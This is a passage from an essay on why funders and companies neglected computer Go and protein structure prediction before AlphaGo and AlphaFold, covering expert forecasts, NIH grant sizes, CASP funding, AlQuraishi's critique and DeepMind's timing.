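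AlphaFold hasn't been an obvious commercial success either. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026 that AlphaFold had brought Google prestige but little direct revenue. Hassabis's decision to make it widely available for free had reportedly caused friction inside the company. But DeepMind launched a drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to build on the research, so it expected some return.

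Lack of profit is a good explanation for why companies ignored Go. It is a weaker explanation for protein structure prediction, because public agencies funded much of the academic research and did not need to make money from it.

### How hard experts expected Go to be

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | perhaps 100 years or more until a computer beats humans |
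| 1998 | Ing Cup press page | little prospect of winning the top prize for at least ten years |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | superhuman play within four years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | about ten years |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, researcher on game-playing programs | five years at most until superhuman play |

Hut gave his forecast to the New York Times in the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and it was wrong by at least eight decades. The much more cautious Ing Cup forecast was right, since the best programs reached only 4 or 5 dan in 2012 and the young players in the Ing Cup were around amateur 6 dan.

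Go programs of the late 1990s were also weaker than their tournament results suggested. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur ranked 5 kyu, beat HandTalk after giving it a 20-stone handicap, according to computer-go.info. He was playing the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament version, and he had spent many games learning to exploit its mistakes. A sponsor who saw that game would have had good reason to think superhuman Go was decades away.

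Expert opinion was divided by 2015. At a conference that year, Brundage asked Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, for his estimate. Brundage objects that claims of a decade-long wait rest on a few selected quotations, because nobody had surveyed experts rigorously. But Coulom knew computer Go better than almost anyone, so a sponsor who asked him would have had little reason to doubt his answer.

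These forecasts were mostly about when a program would succeed, and they did not specify how much anyone would spend. A sponsor needed to know how much sooner a large budget would bring success. Brundage reports one discussion of that question, at a gathering of game AI specialists about a year before the Lee Sedol match. According to Alex Champandard, the specialists generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress in Go. They apparently gave no number of years, but their view is compatible with Coulom's if he assumed that only very small teams would keep working on Go programs.

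Pessimism may also have been partly self-fulfilling. If sponsors stay away because progress is slow, progress stays slow, and the next forecaster extends the same trend. This can't fully explain the slow progress of the 1990s, when researchers didn't yet have an effective search method.

### Grants for one laboratory at a time

Protein structure prediction did receive public funding, but in small amounts. In 2020, NIH gave Jinbo Xu $319,222 for *New Computational Methods for Data-driven Protein Structure Prediction*, Yang Zhang $431,776 for *Advanced approaches to protein structure prediction*, and Jianlin Cheng of the University of Missouri $342,270 for *Distance-based ab initio protein structure prediction*.

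The three grants add up to $1.09 million, about a third of the estimated annual pay for a team the size of DeepMind's. Each grant would have paid for about one AI researcher, with little or nothing left for computers.

A single grant understates a group's funding, though. Zhang received another $722,354 in the same year for NIH's *Structure-based functional annotation of microbial genomes* (2020), to use protein structures to work out what microbial proteins do. This grant was larger than his grant for predicting structures.

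Grants often came with duties besides developing algorithms. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $551,238 from the National Science Foundation for the prediction website run by Xu's institute, or about $138,000 a year over the four years to mid-2017. The project was supposed to develop new algorithms, predict protein functions, maintain a service for outside users, and train students and future schoolteachers.

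The small size of these grants helps explain why academic laboratories had so few software engineers. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* argues that this shortage mattered because AlphaFold probably owed much of its success to scaling up its training, which is largely an engineering problem. Small grants did not prevent good ideas, and Xu's group brought residual networks into the field six years into its NIH project. That funding was sustained, but it was enough only for a small laboratory, not a large engineering team.

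CASP itself was cheap. Its annual grant was $638,701 in 2020 (NIH, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction*, 2020) and $638,990 in 2024 (NIH, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, 2024). The grant grew by $289 in the four years after AlphaFold 2's success, while American prices rose by about a fifth. The listed project period ended in May 2025, and reports that year described CASP as in financial trouble. It survived, and the prediction season of its seventeenth round ended in September 2026, according to CASP (2026).

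The NIH spent far more on experiments than on prediction. The four large centres of the Protein Structure Initiative cost $40 million in one year, 37 times the total of the three prediction grants, although the figures are more than a decade apart. This preference was reasonable, since biologists could use solved structures immediately. A large programme for prediction might also have met resistance. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* reports that the Protein Structure Initiative was controversial, and that its end pleased scientists who wanted the NIH to award more small grants.

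### Rival groups and a two-year cycle

In an essay written just after AlphaFold's debut in 2018, AlQuraishi called the result "a serious indictment of academic science". He could understand the neglect of Go, which had a handful of researchers and no direct applications. But protein structure was a central problem in biochemistry, with far more people working on it.

He put much of the blame on the groups' secrecy between CASP rounds, whereas machine learning researchers typically share results every few months. Suppose a method needs five successive ideas, each from a different group that has to see the previous one first. If each group waits two years to see the previous idea, the process takes eight years, but if the wait is six months, it takes two. This exaggerates the real delay, because groups also published between rounds and could make several advances of their own.

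AlQuraishi wanted to keep CASP. He thought DeepMind's result would have been much less convincing without a blind test. He also wanted researchers to release their code and use shared datasets between rounds, and had built one such dataset himself.

Secrecy can explain why the groups took so long to combine their ideas, but not why funders kept supporting them separately. A funder could have required grant recipients to share results sooner, which would have cost almost nothing. By AlQuraishi's estimate, this might have produced a result like the first AlphaFold's up to two years earlier. It would have sped up AlphaFold 2 less, because that system also needed ideas that no protein group had in 2016.

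He later softened his view of the 2018 result. After CASP14, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he described it as within the usual expectations of academic progress, though faster. That makes the 2018 result weaker evidence that academic science had failed. He had called the sociological part of his 2018 essay a "rant" and left it out of the journal version.

### Why drug companies did so little

AlQuraishi was even harsher about drug companies, which he said had spent "virtually no resources" on structure prediction despite having far more reason than Google to care about it. He compared this to a drug company winning the leading image recognition contest while technology companies ignored the field, which would be hard to believe because technology companies fund a great deal of basic research. He argued that drug companies mostly paid for work on particular drugs.

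His essay also contains some of the best arguments in their defence. A chemist designing a drug often needs to know the shape of the drug's binding site to within about 1 ångström. In 2018 AlQuraishi was unsure whether the field had made any detectable progress towards that accuracy. Drug companies could also determine structures by experiment in their own laboratories. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, their private collections for some families of proteins were at least as large as the PDB's.

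Later results support this defence. CASP's organisers say that in the 2024 round, deep learning often fell short of experimental accuracy for proteins bound to small molecules, the structures drug designers most need. DeepMind also released its predictions for free, so the companies got many of the benefits without paying for the research.

A company that cared only about its own profits could therefore reasonably have left the work to others. In structure prediction, at least, this neglect probably set science back less than AlQuraishi suggested when he wrote that it may have robbed biology of "decades of progress". Most protein families had too few known sequences until the 2010s, so a drug company that started in the 1990s would have faced the same shortage.

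### Was it a mistake on what people knew?

Funders probably had little reason to invest in Go before 2006. Programs were very weak, faster hardware helped little, and the people who followed the field most closely expected success to take at least ten more years. A sponsor might still have funded the research that led to Monte Carlo tree search, but could not have known that this was the method Go programs needed.

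After 2006, the question is how much a sponsor had to risk at once. Suppose that a small trial costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of producing results good enough to justify a $6 million project, which then has a 50% chance of success. The overall chance of success is 5%, and the average cost is

$500,000 + 0.10 × $6 million = $1.1 million

A superhuman program would therefore have to be worth $22 million to the sponsor. If the sponsor commits all $6.5 million at the start, the required value rises to $130 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small trial could have made sense even when experts were pessimistic. The obvious trial was a larger move-prediction network, which would have run on a single graphics card in 2008.

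Hardly anyone paid for such trials. That may have been a mistake, but it was a small one for any particular sponsor, because superhuman Go would not have cured a disease and a company that wanted publicity had many other ways to get it.

The case against public funders is stronger for proteins than for Go, because everyone agreed that the protein problem was important. Until 2011, when contacts inferred from evolutionary data proved useful, funders could reasonably have doubted that prediction from sequences would work. After that, funding one team of ten people alongside the small grants would have been a reasonable bet, even if nobody foresaw AlphaFold 2.

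Looking only at Go and proteins also makes funders' decisions seem worse than they were. Both problems turned out to be solvable with similar methods, but many others that looked equally promising in 2005 remain unsolved. A fair assessment would count the money funders saved by not investing in those.

### Did DeepMind wait until the problems were ripe?

DeepMind may have invested in Go and protein structure prediction because they had just become solvable. If so, its quick success is only weak evidence that earlier funding would have solved them sooner.

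Suppose that the last technique needed for the medieval handwriting program from the first section appeared in 2013, and that a laboratory starts work in 2016 and succeeds in 2018. If it started because it had noticed the new technique, its success does not suggest that an earlier start would have worked. If it started because a donor happened to leave it money that year, its start date had nothing to do with the state of the field, so its quick success would suggest that the problem may have been solvable for some time already.

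For Go, the evidence suggests that funders passed over the problem deliberately. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis says DeepMind, founded in 2010, used games as a testing ground from its early days, and he calls Go the pinnacle for game AI. DeepMind therefore had a reason to take up Go several years before it did. According to TwinMind's automatic summary of *David Silver*, a 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast interview with AlphaGo's lead researcher, the work began as a scientific investigation with Aja Huang and Chris Maddison, prompted by the success of deep learning in image recognition in 2012. DeepMind gave it more people only after the results looked promising.

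On that account, AlphaGo's timing depended largely on an idea from another field. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the same year that Maddison and his colleagues published their network, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of the money from that of the idea. Clark and Storkey's independent work suggests that the idea was enough to start the work, and that money mattered more when DeepMind scaled it up.

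For proteins, DeepMind's own schedule mattered more. Hassabis said in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that the AlphaFold project began "roughly the day after" the team returned from the Lee Sedol match in March 2016. He and Silver had been discussing what to do next, and he felt it was time to try something really hard in science. (Scientific American's 2026 article dates the start to 2018, but that was the year AlphaFold first competed in CASP.) If the match had taken place two years earlier, DeepMind might have started on proteins two years earlier too.

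Hassabis's interest in proteins came partly from Foldit, an online game released in 2008 in which players fold proteins by hand. IMD, a Swiss business school, quotes him saying that players seemed to have trained their intuition to find shapes that brute-force computing couldn't. AlphaGo's policy network played a similar role in Go, and AlphaGo's success gave him reason to think a neural network could do the same for proteins.

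He also had general criteria for choosing problems. According to Sosnick (2023), protein prediction attracted him because it involved a massive search, the PDB held over 100,000 structures for training, and researchers could easily measure success. Moult also says that DeepMind wanted a problem where it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. The search had always been massive, and CASP had been measuring success since the 1990s. Only the amount of data had changed recently, and OpenFold's experiments suggest that a tenth as many structures might have been nearly enough. These criteria therefore explain DeepMind's choice of proteins better than they explain why it made that choice in 2016.

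DeepMind started work on protein structure months before the 2016 CASP results came out, so it was not reacting to the field's sudden progress there either. But it could already see that contacts predicted from evolution worked, and residual networks had appeared only three months before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Its start date was therefore partly an accident of AlphaGo's schedule. The timing was lucky, because a team that started in 2014 would have had good maps of evolutionary couplings but neither residual networks nor transformers, and might have spent its first few years looking for substitutes.
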